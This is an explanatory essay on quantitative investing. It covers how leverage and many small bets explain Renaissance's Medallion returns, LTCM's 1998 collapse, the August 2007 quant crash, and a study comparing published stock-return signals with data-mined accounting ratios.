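Angelo Calvello (2020) thought Cornell was asking for the wrong thing. In *The Medallion Fund, Skepticism, and a Failure to Comprehend*, published in *Institutional Investor*, he argues that finance professionals see investing as a human activity, and so assume that human reason must be able to explain the results. He thinks this assumption is partly to blame for the poor record of active fund managers. He points to AI systems that learn without human data or expertise and reach results people can't match, and suggests investors could build similar systems.

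Calvello is right that Cornell's failure to find an explanation isn't evidence against the fund. But he gives no evidence that Medallion's methods are beyond human reason, and Penavic's description of them as models of human behaviour suggests they aren't. Calvello also dismisses the objection that markets are too noisy for such systems, because he considers noise a human construct. But a trader can measure noise by counting how often predictions are wrong, which at Medallion was apparently almost half the time.

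Cornell asked why the fund as a whole made so much money, and that question has a fairly ordinary answer even if nobody can explain the signals. Zuckerman told Whyte that people overlook the fund's cheap and ample leverage. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, suspected that the fund benefited from very low trading costs, employees who rarely left and took few secrets when they did, and the discipline not to accept too much money. A hedge fund consultant said that Medallion was closer to a high-speed trading firm, which needs a lot of technology but not much capital, so its percentage return looks enormous next to an ordinary fund's.

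### Small edges, many bets and borrowed money

Brown described the mechanism to a US Senate subcommittee in 2014, at a hearing on how hedge funds had used complex options to save billions of dollars in tax. Without leverage, he said, the firm's models "produce modest returns with very low volatility". The subcommittee found that Renaissance could borrow $17 for every dollar it invested and made 26 to 39 million trades a year, according to Institutional Investor's *The Secret to Medallion’s Returns*.

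The predictions themselves were only slightly better than a coin toss. Mercer reportedly told a friend that the firm was right 50.75 per cent of the time. Suppose each bet wins or loses one dollar. The average gain is then 0.5075 − 0.4925 = 0.015 dollars, and the standard deviation is almost exactly one dollar. For *n* independent bets, the expected gain is 0.015 × *n* and the standard deviation is √*n*, so:

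expected gain / standard deviation = 0.015 × √*n*

Even a small correlation between the bets limits the ratio. If every pair of bets has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ instead of *n*. The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of bets, so the ratio can never rise above 0.015/√ρ, however many bets are made. With a correlation of 0.0001, the limit is 1.5.

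| Number of bets | Ratio if independent | Chance of an overall loss | Ratio if correlation is 0.0001 | Chance of an overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 44% | 0.15 | 44% |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 7% | 1.06 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 15 | practically zero | 1.49 | 7% |

If these are the bets of one year, the ratio is roughly a yearly Sharpe ratio. According to Novel Investor, Medallion's Sharpe ratio was 6 in 2003. At Mercer's hit rate, 160,000 independent bets a year would give that ratio, and 26 million would give about 76. Medallion's trades must therefore overlap a lot, or costs must take much of the gain. Both are likely, since the firm split its orders into small pieces to avoid moving prices, and many trades would have been parts of the same bet. Even so, if the hit rate is right and the stakes are equal, a ratio of 6 allows an average correlation between trades of no more than about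 six in a million.

To keep the correlation that low, a fund has to cancel out whatever its bets have in common, such as exposure to the overall movement of the market. This may be why Simons wanted one system that took every position into account. Adding foreign markets also helped smooth returns.

Trading costs matter just as much. If the price of a typical holding moves by 1 per cent before the fund sells it, an edge of 0.015 is worth 0.015 per cent, or 1.5 cents for every $100 traded. A fund that pays two cents per $100 in costs loses money on the same predictions. Mercer's figure came second-hand, and it isn't clear whether he was counting wins before or after costs.

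Leverage turns a small, steady return into a large one. Brown didn't say what he meant by "modest", but suppose the models earned 4 per cent a year above the cost of borrowing, with a volatility of 0.67 per cent. With $18 of holdings for each dollar of its own, a fund would make 72 per cent with a volatility of 12 per cent. The Sharpe ratio is 6 in both cases. But a fall of about 5.6 per cent in the value of the holdings would wipe out the fund's own money. For part of this period, Medallion limited that risk by buying options from banks on baskets of stocks that its computers chose. The banks owned the stocks, and Medallion could lose no more than it had paid for the options.

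### The slower funds for outsiders

Medallion's method works only on a limited amount of money, because larger trades move prices more. In 2005, Renaissance removed the fund's last outside investors and launched the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund for outsiders. It has kept Medallion at around $10 billion. An investor in Medallion told Institutional Investor that the equities fund holds its positions for six months to a year, while Medallion trades much faster and uses more leverage.

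A fund that trades less often has less reliable annual returns, even with the same hit rate. A fund making 3,000 independent bets a year at Medallion's hit rate would have a ratio of expected gain to standard deviation of only about 0.82, so it would lose money about one year in five. The equities fund lost 16 per cent in 2008, when Medallion made 82 per cent after fees.

The difference was even more striking in 2020. The equities fund lost 19 per cent and the firm's two other public funds lost 32 and 31 per cent, according to investor letters described in Bloomberg's *Renaissance Clients Pull Out After Firm’s Rotten Run of Results*. Medallion gained 76 per cent, though this figure comes from one of its investors.

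Renaissance blamed its hedging. The public funds used models to estimate their beta, which is how much their holdings tend to move with the market, and adjusted their exposure to match. The firm told clients that the funds had too little protection when the market crashed in March, and that the models then "overcompensated", leaving them with too much when it recovered. The second error cost more than the first. The equities fund fell 14 per cent in the first quarter, less than the S&P 500's fall of almost 20 per cent. Over the next nine months, the index gained 47 per cent while the fund lost another 6 per cent.

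Renaissance had said it was looking for ways to improve its models, so it is hard to accept the Medallion investor's claim that there was nothing wrong with them and "it's just the world is wrong".

In December 2020 Renaissance wrote to clients that, according to its own model, results this bad should occur occasionally in such a long record, and that even good investments sometimes "perform horribly". This may well be true, but a fund without an edge could send the same letter, and clients could not check the firm's calculation. Over about two months, they asked to withdraw at least $5 billion, and the equities fund lost another 9.5 per cent in January.

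The public funds have done well in 2026. The equities fund gained 6 per cent in October, when many other hedge funds lost money, bringing its gain for the year to 12.3 per cent, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*. The Diversified Alpha fund, which had lost 32 per cent in 2020, was up 22.4 per cent. These ten months are no better as evidence than the bad year was, so a client who left in 2021 still can't tell whether leaving was a mistake.

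### Feedback in place of an explanation

Medallion's staff were in a much better position to judge their own fund. A fund with a Sharpe ratio of 6 should reach an expected t-statistic of 2 in about six weeks, compared with eleven years for momentum. Evidence against such an edge accumulates just as quickly. Suppose an operator is 99 per cent sure that a fund has a Sharpe ratio of 6 rather than no edge at all, and the fund then loses money over three months. A fund with that edge has roughly a one in 740 chance of such a loss, so the operator should be only about 21 per cent sure afterwards. If the claimed ratio were 0.61, the operator would still be almost 99 per cent sure.

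Medallion's results came in so quickly that they would soon have outweighed almost any opinion about why a signal worked. When the technology bubble burst in 2000, for instance, the fund lost heavily on a strategy of buying shares that had risen the week before. The staff switched the strategy off without needing to settle the academic argument about momentum, and the fund went back to making money.

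But fast feedback tests signals only under conditions that have already occurred. A seller of VIX futures can make money on most days for years, and only someone who knows why the trade pays will expect a large loss. Correlations can also jump when many funds have to sell at once. Renaissance's researchers may not know which of their unexplained signals depend on the same cause until those signals fail together, which could be too late if the fund is highly leveraged.

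Renaissance seems to have taken this risk seriously. Nick Patterson, a researcher there, said the firm always believed its models reflected only some aspects of reality. Its system tended to cut positions automatically when a strategy was failing or markets became volatile. Simons also overrode the model several times, including in August 2007. Because the firm relied on limits to its losses and human judgement as well as feedback, it's hard to say how Medallion would have done on feedback alone.

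Renaissance is also only one firm. Its t-statistic rules out luck as the source of its own profits, but doesn't show how many other firms traded unexplained signals and went out of business, and nobody has counted them. Renaissance's record is also hard for outsiders to check. AIER points out that Zuckerman's figures seem to come from insiders and the fund's annual reports, and Bawa (2026), in *Renaissance and Citadel Tell the SEC Their Employee Funds Are Zero Percent*, notes that no independent party values Medallion's assets.

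Finally, the staff may understand more than they say. A firm that has found a good explanation for a signal has good reason to keep it private, because a rival could use it to look for the same signal. Saying that the signals make no sense doesn't give rivals that help. Frey's and Mercer's accounts differ enough that at least one of them was probably simplifying, and Renaissance hasn't published anything that would show which.

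## Explained strategies that failed: Long-Term Capital Management and August 2007

The managers of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) could explain their trades far better than Renaissance's researchers could explain theirs. The hedge fund opened in 1994, and its partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics. It returned about 40 per cent after fees in both 1995 and 1996 and slightly less than 20 per cent in 1997, according to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which consisted of the heads of four US financial authorities. The fund lost almost 90 per cent of its capital between January and September 1998, according to GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), an investigation for members of the US Congress.

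### A trade between two nearly identical bonds

LTCM's strategies included convergence trades, in which a trader buys one asset, sells a similar but more expensive one short, and waits for the two prices to come together. The textbook example uses two US government bonds, a 30-year bond that has just been issued and a very similar one issued six months earlier. Many investors will pay extra for the new bond because it is easier to sell quickly.

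Say both bonds pay $6 a year, and the new one costs $100 while the old one costs $99. The fund buys the old bond, borrows the new one and sells it. If interest rates rise and both bonds fall by $10, the fund loses $10 on the bond it owns and gains $10 on the one it sold short, so it is betting only that the $1 gap will narrow. Six months later the government issues another 30-year bond, and the investors who want the easiest bond to sell switch to it. If the gap then narrows to 25 cents, the fund makes 75 cents, minus its borrowing costs.

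This reasoning is sound. The same government owes both debts and will repay $100 on each, so the gap has to disappear eventually. The explanation also identifies the counterparty, an investor who willingly pays for convenience. It takes much less than five minutes, so the trade would easily satisfy Lebron.

But 75 cents is less than 1 per cent of the price of a bond, so the fund needs leverage to make the trade worthwhile. If it puts up $4 of its own money for each pair, it holds about $25 of bonds for every dollar of capital, and the 75 cents becomes a return of almost 19 per cent. If the gap widens from $1 to $3 instead, the fund loses half its money, and at $5 it loses all of it. The explanation gives a good reason to expect the gap to close eventually, but it doesn't show how far the gap can widen first.

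The fund's lenders check the value of the bonds every day and demand more collateral as the gap widens. After losing $2 of its $4, the fund has to close half of its position to bring its leverage back to 25 to 1. Selling the old bonds and buying back the new ones widens the gap further. The fund has to shrink the trade when, by its own reasoning, it has the most reason to expand it, because a narrowing from $3 to 25 cents would now earn $2.75, much more than the trade offered at the start.

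### How LTCM ran out of money

At the end of 1997 LTCM returned $2.7 billion to its investors, which left it with $4.8 billion of capital, but it apparently didn't shrink its positions to match. In August 1998 it held more than $125 billion of assets, about 26 times its capital at the start of the year. It also had derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other prices, with a face value of about $1.4 trillion. Banks competed for its business and sometimes let it open a trade without initial collateral.

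High leverage was not unusual on Wall Street. GAO put LTCM's ratio at 28 to 1, compared with 34 to 1 at Goldman Sachs and 30 to 1 at Merrill Lynch. But the securities firms held less volatile assets and had other sources of income.

On 17 August Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world rushed into the safest and most easily sold assets, widening the kind of price gaps that LTCM was betting would narrow. The fund lost $1.8 billion that month, about 1.4 per cent of its assets but 44 per cent of the capital it had left at the end of July.

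LTCM had over 60,000 trades in many countries, and had said it was about as risky as an unleveraged investment in the S&P 500. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets concluded that the fund was diversified across markets but not across strategies, because it was generally betting that gaps between related prices would narrow. Its models had also underestimated the effect of its own positions on prices. In a few futures markets it held well over 10 per cent of outstanding contracts, so it couldn't sell quickly without moving prices against itself.

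Other firms held related positions. Some may have copied LTCM, but anyone looking for bonds that were cheaper than nearly identical ones would have found many of the same pairs. When the price gaps widened, these firms lost money too and had reason to sell. Meanwhile, LTCM's trading partners tried to value its positions at the prices a hurried sale would bring, which increased the collateral they could demand. By 21 September, the fund was at risk of defaulting within days. The Federal Reserve feared that a rapid sale by LTCM and the others might cause some markets to stop functioning, so it brought the main creditors together. Fourteen firms put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90 per cent of the fund.

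If LTCM had kept the $2.7 billion, the same dollar losses up to the end of August would have cost it a third of its capital instead of more than half, and it would still have had about $3 billion in late September. It would have held the same trades for the same reasons, but with a much better chance of surviving until the gaps closed.

### A week of losses without any news

In the second week of August 2007, several of the most successful quantitative stock funds had the worst losses in their history. Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", and one Goldman fund lost more than 30 per cent in a week. These funds held long-short portfolios, so the market's overall movement should hardly have affected them.

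Outsiders couldn't see what the funds owned. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, therefore simulated a simple contrarian strategy that buys yesterday's losers and sells yesterday's winners short. With *N* stocks, it sets each day's position as follows:

position in a stock = −(1/*N*) × (its return yesterday − the average return yesterday)

If the average stock rose by 1 per cent and one stock fell by 2 per cent, the strategy buys that stock in proportion to the 3-point shortfall. It sells short a stock that rose by 3 per cent, in proportion to the 2-point excess. The purchases and short sales are equal in total value.

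Like Renaissance's reversal trades, this strategy has a good explanation, which is that it profits from sellers in a hurry. But its simulated average return before trading costs fell from 1.38 per cent a day in 1995 to 0.44 per cent in 2000 and 0.13 per cent in the first eight months of 2007. Nobody could have earned the 1995 return, which required trading almost 4,800 stocks every day, but the decline still suggests that the strategy was becoming less profitable. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline to more competition, better technology and calmer markets. By the start of 2007, funds of the relevant types in one database managed over $160 billion.

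Funds could keep their returns up by borrowing more. Khandani and Lo measure leverage as the value of the shares a fund owns plus the value of the shares it has sold short, divided by its capital, so a fund with $100 of each and $100 of capital has leverage of 2 to 1. To match what the strategy earned at 2 to 1 in 1998, a fund needed almost 8 to 1 in 2006 and 9 to 1 in 2007. The table gives the simulated returns for the week.

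| August 2007 | Strategy at 2 to 1 | Strategy at 8 to 1 | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | 0.50% | 2.01% | 2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | 0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | 1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | 5.92% | 23.67% | 0.04% |

A fund that held its positions all week at 8 to 1 leverage would have lost about 5.5 per cent. If it had halved them on Thursday night, it would have lost about 15 per cent, and if it had sold everything then, about 24 per cent. Many funds did cut their risk after three days of heavy losses, which made their losses for the week much larger.

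### The unwind hypothesis

Khandani and Lo suggest that the losses began when at least one large fund or bank trading desk quickly closed its positions. It may have needed cash because of mortgage losses unrelated to its stocks. As it sold the shares it owned and bought back those it had sold short, it moved prices against every other fund with similar positions. Those funds then cut their own positions, which caused further losses. Prices recovered on Friday because the selling had ended or new buyers had noticed the bargains.

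Several details fit this explanation. There was no big news on Tuesday or Wednesday, and the market rose on both days. The quick rebound also suggests that the earlier moves hadn't reflected new information about the companies. The simulated strategy made money on all three bad days among the smallest tenth of companies, whose shares large funds can't easily trade. It lost the most, up to 9.3 per cent over the three days, among some of the mid-sized companies that these funds probably preferred.

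In 1998, by contrast, the same simulated strategy came through the Russian default and LTCM's collapse with little damage. The explanation for its profits was the same in both years, but by 2007 funds were running similar strategies with far more money and more leverage, and more firms probably traded both stocks and credit.

Khandani and Lo imagine that many large funds buy stocks with odd identification numbers and sell short those with even ones. There is no reason for this strategy to make money. But if one of the funds suddenly had to close its positions, all the others would lose money, and while the forced selling lasted, their losses would be the same as if the strategy had an excellent explanation.

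A follow-up paper with the same main title, Khandani and Lo's *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2008), examined about 805 million actual trades from July to September 2007. They ranked stocks by five well-known signals, three based on cheapness and two on momentum. From late July, these rankings explained an unusually large part of the differences in how heavily stocks traded, as one would expect if funds that used such signals were closing their positions. The simulations pointed to a brief wave of selling from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August, and a longer one from the opening on 6 August until about 1 p.m.

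The data also suggested a second cause to Khandani and Lo, who think that some fast-trading hedge funds withdrew around 8 August, leaving fewer buyers just when sellers needed them. These funds had taken over much of the work of market makers, who stand ready to buy when others want to sell, but unlike official market makers they were free to stop. A strategy that imitated them by buying the stocks that had fallen most in the previous five minutes usually made about 0.05 per cent per trade in late July, but lost an average of 0.19 per cent on 8 August. A trader who took the contrarian positions based on that day's returns and held them for five days would have made 8.2 per cent without extra leverage.

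Khandani and Lo stress that all of this evidence is indirect. They had no access to any fund's records, and they can't tell whether a lender forced the first sale or several managers independently decided to be careful. Still, the trading data make the general account much more convincing than the first paper could, because heavy trading in exactly the stocks that the signals favoured or rejected is hard to explain otherwise.

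### What Renaissance did

Medallion lost almost $1 billion in a few days, about a fifth of the fund. The Reformed Broker's *The Billion-Dollar Lesson* quotes a Bloomberg article by Katherine Burton, in which insiders say that Renaissance's executives feared for the fund's survival and were about to start selling when the market rebounded. Zuckerman's book counts the episode among the times when Simons overrode the model, so it isn't clear how much they intervened. *Simons at Renaissance Cracks Code, Doubling Assets* (Teitelbaum, 2007) reports that Medallion finished August up 3.9 per cent. The fund finished the year up 85.9 per cent. In Burton's account, the executives drew the lesson "Don't mess with the models."

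Medallion's loss is hard to reconcile with Mercer's argument that signals that make no sense are safe from competitors. Either the fund's positions overlapped with those of other funds despite its strange signals, or its ordinary reversal trades dominated that week. Teitelbaum reports that four of Renaissance's ten largest stock holdings in June were also among the top ten at AQR, a rival quantitative firm. This overlap may reflect Renaissance's much larger equities fund more than Medallion. But two firms can easily choose the same stocks without copying each other, because their computers search much of the same historical data.

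The lesson was right for that week but would be dangerous as a general rule. Renaissance had done well by breaking it before. By April 1989 Medallion had lost about 30 per cent from its peak, and James Ax, the mathematician whose models it used, wanted to keep trading because he had allowed for a loss of that size. Simons stopped trading instead. His colleagues spent six months rebuilding the system, and in 1990 the fund made 55.9 per cent after fees, though nobody knows what Ax's version would have earned.

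The timing of Friday's rebound also matters. LTCM's partners had excellent reasons to expect their gaps to close, but the gaps kept widening for weeks and the fund ran out of cash. If the selling in 2007 had lasted as long, sticking to its models might have destroyed Medallion. The Reformed Broker accepts that a leveraged fund has to think about survival, but claims that for most investors giving up is "always a wrong move". This goes too far, because an investor whose strategy has no edge should give up, with or without leverage.

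On the Thursday night, a manager needed to know whether other funds' selling had caused the losses, and whether their own fund could last until the selling stopped. An explanation of the strategy could help with the first question. A manager who knew that the profits came from trading with hurried sellers had some reason to expect a rebound after an unusually large hurried sale. The answer to the second depended on the fund's cash, its lenders and how many other funds still had to sell.

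### Knowing who else holds the trade

A trader can be right about why an edge exists and badly wrong about crowding, which means that many traders hold the same positions. The reason for the bond trade involves only two bonds and the investors who prefer one of them. The danger from crowding depends on other firms' portfolios, how much they have borrowed and how soon their lenders will demand repayment. A good explanation can make crowding worse, because rivals will find it convincing too.

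A defender of Lebron's rule can reply that a full explanation would include crowding, since traders who ought to know who is on the other side of a trade ought also to know who is on the same side. This reply has some merit. LTCM knew the size of its own positions and could have thought harder about what would happen when it tried to sell them. In 2007 anyone could have noticed that reversal trades were earning less each year while more money went into them, and a manager who responded by doubling the fund's leverage was ignoring a warning.

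But most of the other information was unavailable, because funds keep their positions secret. Goldman Sachs's asset managers wrote afterwards that it wasn't clear there had been any obvious warning signs, though they had an interest in thinking so. In their first paper, Khandani and Lo assumed that some people inside the industry knew what had happened. A year later they thought instead that even the firms involved might not have understood the wider situation.

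Knowing that many others held similar positions would not necessarily have kept the funds safe. If they had all agreed to borrow less, each could have gained by quietly borrowing more while the others kept to the agreement. A manager who cut leverage alone would have reported lower returns than competitors for years, and investors might have left the fund before the crash.

The reply also changes Lebron's rule a great deal, because a trader would have to continuously estimate what secretive competitors own and owe, rather than give a reason that takes five minutes to explain. And if an explanation is full only when it covers everything that could go wrong, no fully explained strategy can ever fail, and the rule no longer helps someone decide whether to trade.

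It is more practical to treat crowding as a separate risk, which traders can watch for whether or not they can explain their signals. They can compare their daily results with simple public strategies, look at the holdings that large funds must disclose, and borrow little enough to survive a week like that of 6 August 2007. A firm that could not explain its model at all could have run Khandani and Lo's simulation in 2006, seen how far the profits had fallen, and cut its leverage.

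## A test of explained predictors against 29,000 mined ratios

Renaissance and LTCM are only two firms, and each side of the argument can find reasons to call the other's example unusual. Comparing many explained signals with many unexplained ones should be more informative. In a paper first posted in December 2022 and last revised in December 2025, Chen and colleagues compared US stock signals from academic journals with signals that a computer found by searching 29,000 accounting ratios for high t-statistics. In later years, the returns of both groups were about half of their original level.

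The economist Tyler Cowen linked to the paper by Chen and colleagues in February 2026, commenting that finance theory is in "even more trouble than we had thought". Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had reason to hope for a different result, because he wrote his dissertation on an elaborate theoretical model of why cheap stocks earn more. He recalled in a 2024 episode of the Rational Reminder podcast, *Is Everything I was Taught About Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing Wrong?!*, that he used to wake up at night to check that his computer was still converging on a solution.

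### Why theory was supposed to help

Cochrane's advice to look for the economic sources of risk assumes that a risk premium can survive publication, whereas investors may stop making a mistake once they read about it. Publication might even raise the premium, because investors who learn that a group of stocks is risky may sell them, and those who buy at the lower price can expect to earn more.

Other economists hoped theory would protect against luck. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014) argued in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* that researchers had tried so many signals that a new one should need a t-statistic above 3, and that most claimed findings in financial economics are likely false. But in the published version they wanted a lower hurdle for signals derived from theory. Economic theories rest on a few principles, so a researcher who starts from a theory has fewer signals to choose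 from.

Chen thinks Harvey and his co-authors exaggerated the problem by treating results that weren't significant enough as false. He estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of the significant published signals are worthless, and has written a paper titled *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*. So both sides could accept that theory helps, and disagree only about how much researchers need it.

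Chen and colleagues quote Cochrane's advice as the belief they are testing. They also put it in a simple model, which treats a signal's return as the sum of a lasting part and luck:

original return = lasting part + luck in the original period

later return = lasting part + luck in the later period

Later luck is unpredictable, so it averages out to zero across many signals. Suppose two groups of signals both originally earned 1 per cent a month. Explanations help if the lasting part averages, say, 0.7 per cent in the explained group and 0.5 per cent in the other. If it averages 0.5 per cent in both, the explanations added no information beyond the t-statistics. The model leaves out competition, which can reduce the lasting part, and some of the best objections to the study rest on that omission.

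### Building signals without a theory

Chen and colleagues started with 242 items, nearly all from companies' annual accounts, such as sales, debt and inventories. They divided one item by another, such as debt by total assets. They also divided the one-year change in an item by the previous year's value of another, such as the change in inventories by the previous year's sales. Their only restriction was that the denominator had to be positive for more than a quarter of firms in 1963. This gave 29,315 ratios, most of which have probably never interested an analyst. They ranked stocks by each ratio and built a long-short portfolio from the top and bottom tenths, much as Jegadeesh and Titman had done with past returns.

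The explained group came from 212 signals that Chen and Tom Zimmermann had earlier reproduced from academic journals. They dropped five that barely worked when reproduced and five with less than nine years of later returns. They then kept at most two from any paper, which left 173.

Each published signal had its own set of mined ratios for comparison. For a signal originally tested on data from 1963 to 1990, the computer searched all the ratios for portfolios with a t-statistic above 2 over the same years, and swapped the two sides of the portfolio if a ratio predicted returns in the opposite direction. About 6,000 ratios typically passed, and their average return became the benchmark. An investor in 1990 with no knowledge of economics could in principle have run the same search.

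The signals had earned very different amounts, so the researchers scaled each one's returns to average 100 basis points (1 per cent) a month in its original period. If a signal earned 0.5 per cent a month originally and 0.3 per cent afterwards, its scaled return fell from 100 to 60 basis points.

### What was left afterwards

In *The Emperor Has No Alpha*, the quantitative trader Samir Varma reports from the newest version that the published signals kept 56 per cent of their return and the mined ones 50 or 51 per cent. After subtracting the return that came from moving with the market, the published signals kept 60 per cent and the mined ones 52 per cent. After a further adjustment for company size, cheapness and momentum, the mined signals kept more. The margins of error overlap, so the published signals may not have been better.

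Even if the advantage is real, it is small. On a signal that originally earned 1 per cent a month, five or six points come to 0.05 or 0.06 per cent a month. Peer review takes about five years on average, and referees ask for extra statistical tests as well as an explanation, but the whole process added very little to what an investor could have learned from the original t-statistic.

A published signal with a t-statistic of 2 would be at a disadvantage against mined signals with a t-statistic of 6. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only mined signals whose t-statistics were within 10 per cent of the published signal's and whose returns were within 30 per cent. They then removed any mined signal whose correlation with the published one was above 0.10, in case the search had merely found the published signal again. Neither step changed the results much.

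None of these returns allows for trading costs, which Chen said on the podcast would have taken 25 to 30 per cent of the original returns. If a signal's return falls from 1 per cent a month to 0.5 and its costs stay at about 0.27, the trader's profit falls by more than two-thirds, from 0.73 to 0.23 per cent. The drop may be larger since 2005. A paper Chen wrote with Ivo Welch concludes that the excess returns "are gone" after that year, once the tiniest companies are left out and the results are adjusted for data mining.

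### Signals that came with a theory of risk

Two of the researchers read each original paper, picked out a passage that summed up its argument and classified the explanation. They put the classifications online so that others could object.

| Explanation in the original paper | Number of signals | Example | Later return compared with mined signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 34 | Firms that own a lot of property suffer more in bad times | Similar or worse |
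| Mispricing | 105 | Investors react too slowly when a firm buys back its shares | Similar |
| None, or undecided | 34 | Small firms beat large ones for unknown reasons | Somewhat better |

Cochrane's argument implies that the 34 risk-based signals should have lasted best. But in one set of estimates, they lost about 66 per cent of their return after the original period, compared with about 43 per cent for the other signals. The researchers could reject, at the 0.1 per cent level, the hypothesis that risk-based signals don't decay.

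It is much less certain that the risk-based signals decayed faster than the others. The extra 23 points had a standard error of about 15, so the t-statistic is only about 1.6. The true difference could plausibly be 50 points, or it could slightly favour them.

This uncertainty may be why the paper's main claim about risk has changed so often. In the March 2023 version, Chen and colleagues reported that risk-based signals lost 65 per cent of their return after publication, compared with 50 per cent for the rest. That November, they wrote that every group had lost 50 per cent. In the June 2024 abstract, they again stressed that signals with risk explanations or equilibrium models had done worse than others, and suggested that peer review mislabels mispricing as risk. In the newest abstract, they drop this and say that risk-based research did about as well as data mining, and that only research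 with no commitment to an explanation "shows signs of outperformance". In all four versions, risk explanations gave no protection, and a reader should probably not conclude more than that.

Having a mathematical model behind a signal didn't improve its later returns either. Only 24 of the 173 signals came with one. The researchers sorted these into simple illustrative models, models that cover many periods, and models adjusted to match economic data. The more demanding the type of model, the lower the signals' average return afterwards. The property signal in the table belongs to the most demanding type. Its author, Selale Tuzel, modelled an economy of different firms and matched it to many features of US data. From the end of her sample in 2005 to 2023, the signal earned 8 basis points a month.

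That is a poor return, but a defender of the theory could point out that those years include the property crash of 2008. If firms with a lot of property are risky, a strategy that buys them should do badly in such a period. Also, only six signals were of this type, far too few to show that careful modelling does harm.

Interactive Brokers and Alpha Architect both published a commentary that defends risk explanations against the 2023 version. It disputes the claim that publishing a theory of risk should raise returns, arguing that researchers discover risks investors already knew about. This reasonably explains why returns wouldn't rise after publication. But if investors had known about the risk all along and still disliked it, returns should have stayed roughly where they were, and instead they fell by half or more.

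### Why signals without an explanation did better

Varma reports that signals from papers that take no theoretical position kept 9 to 31 percentage points more of their return, depending on the measure. He concludes that "the less theory you have, the better you do", and thinks the result confirms the view at Renaissance that the signals that last are the ones that are hard to explain.

This reads too much into the category. A paper that doesn't argue for an explanation may still concern a signal that is easy to explain. It may offer several explanations without choosing between them, or focus on measurement instead. One paper in this group showed that a company's payouts to shareholders predict returns better when share buybacks are counted along with dividends, but didn't say whether the cause was risk or mispricing.

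Chen and colleagues suggest a more mundane reason for the difference. Many signals in this group use past returns, which the 29,315 accounting ratios don't contain. Several of those signals did well afterwards, including a version of momentum that ranks whole industries instead of single stocks. Mining past prices might have found them too. In their newest conclusion, they call this group's advantage "modest".

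### Portfolios chosen by ticker letters

To test whether mining any data would work as well as mining accounting ratios, the researchers borrowed a deliberately silly idea from Campbell Harvey. They sorted stocks by the letters of their ticker symbols, the short codes that identify shares on an exchange, such as AAPL for Apple. They made one group for each possible first, second and third letter, plus groups for tickers too short to have a second or third letter, for a total of 80. Buying one group and selling another short gives 3,160 possible portfolios.

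Some of the 3,160 portfolios had t-statistics above 2 in the original periods, as some would in any set that large. Their average return afterwards was about zero. Keeping only those with the top 5 per cent of t-statistics didn't help.

The number of accounting ratios that passed the same test shows why they did better. If all 29,315 had been worthless, about 5 per cent, or 1,470, should have reached a t-statistic of 2 in either direction, but about 6,000 did. Luck should therefore account for no more than about a quarter of the passing ratios, although many ratios overlap, so the lucky share in any one period could be higher or lower. Accounting data seem to contain a far higher proportion of real signals than the 2 per cent in the earlier example.

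Chen and colleagues conclude that the type of data matters and the amount of mining does not. Whether this conflicts with the earlier warning about uncounted backtests depends on what happens to the results. If a researcher keeps every ratio that passes, doubling the number of candidates doubles both the real predictors and the lucky ones, so the proportions stay the same. But if a salesman shows investors only the best backtest, a longer search gives him a more impressive chart, even if none of the candidates has an edge.

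The ticker result also gives Lebron's supporters their best reply to the study, which is that the researchers had a reason to choose accounting data. Varma points out that Benjamin Graham and David Dodd were already using company accounts to pick shares in *Security Analysis* in 1934. A company's profits and debts are obviously connected to what its shares are worth, unlike the letters in its ticker. So the researchers had applied a very broad explanation before the computer started mining the 29,315 ratios.

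This is a fair point, and it supports asking for a reason to look at a particular kind of data. But Lebron's rule requires a reason for each edge. The one-sentence accounting rationale applies equally to all 29,315 ratios, including the thousands that failed. It doesn't help anyone choose among them, and the published explanations were supposed to do that.

### Themes the computer could have found in 1980

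The researchers also asked what data mining would have found in 1980, using only returns from 1963 to 1980. The 20 accounting items that produced the highest t-statistics all belong to themes that later appeared in journals. Firms that invested heavily, issued a lot of shares or debt, or increased their inventories quickly had low returns afterwards. Chen said on the podcast that the investment effect didn't appear in a journal until at least 2004, 24 years after a computer could have found it.

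This complicates the case for starting with theory. In Validea's *Five Questions*, the finance professor Lu Zhang stresses that his model of stock returns began with economic theory, whereas Eugene Fama and Kenneth French's three-factor model began with data. Zhang says he realised in 2005 that investment and profitability were fundamental drivers of differences in stock returns. He may well be right about why they matter, but an investor in 1980 could have traded on the investment effect without waiting for an explanation.

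From 1981 to 2004, these 20 items earned slightly more on average than they had in the original period. From 2005 to 2023, they earned about a third of that original average. Returns due only to luck would have disappeared in 1981, so the computer must have found real edges, which something weakened after 2004.

### Did publication hide an advantage?

A more serious objection to comparing published signals with mined ones is that investors can trade on a signal once it appears in a journal and reduce its return, while the thousands of mined ratios remain unpublished. The published signals could have been better at first and lost their lead because they were published.

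McLean and Pontiff's estimates make this quite plausible. Without the 32 points of decline that they attribute to informed trading, the published signals might have kept about 74 per cent of their original return, far more than the mined ones did. Two of their other findings fit this account. Signals with higher original returns fell more after publication, as one would expect if investors pursued the most attractive ones. And once a signal was published, its portfolio moved more closely with those of other published signals, which suggests that the same people were trading them all.

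Chen instead favors high-speed internet as the cause. It made company accounts easy to obtain and process shortly after most of the papers' samples ended around 2000. An investor in 1990 might have had to request accounts by post and copy out the figures. Easier access would have reduced the returns of published and mined signals equally, and would explain why the 20 items from 1980 lost most of their return after 2004.

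The data can't show which cause mattered more. The researchers split each published signal's history at three dates and compared average monthly returns before and after.

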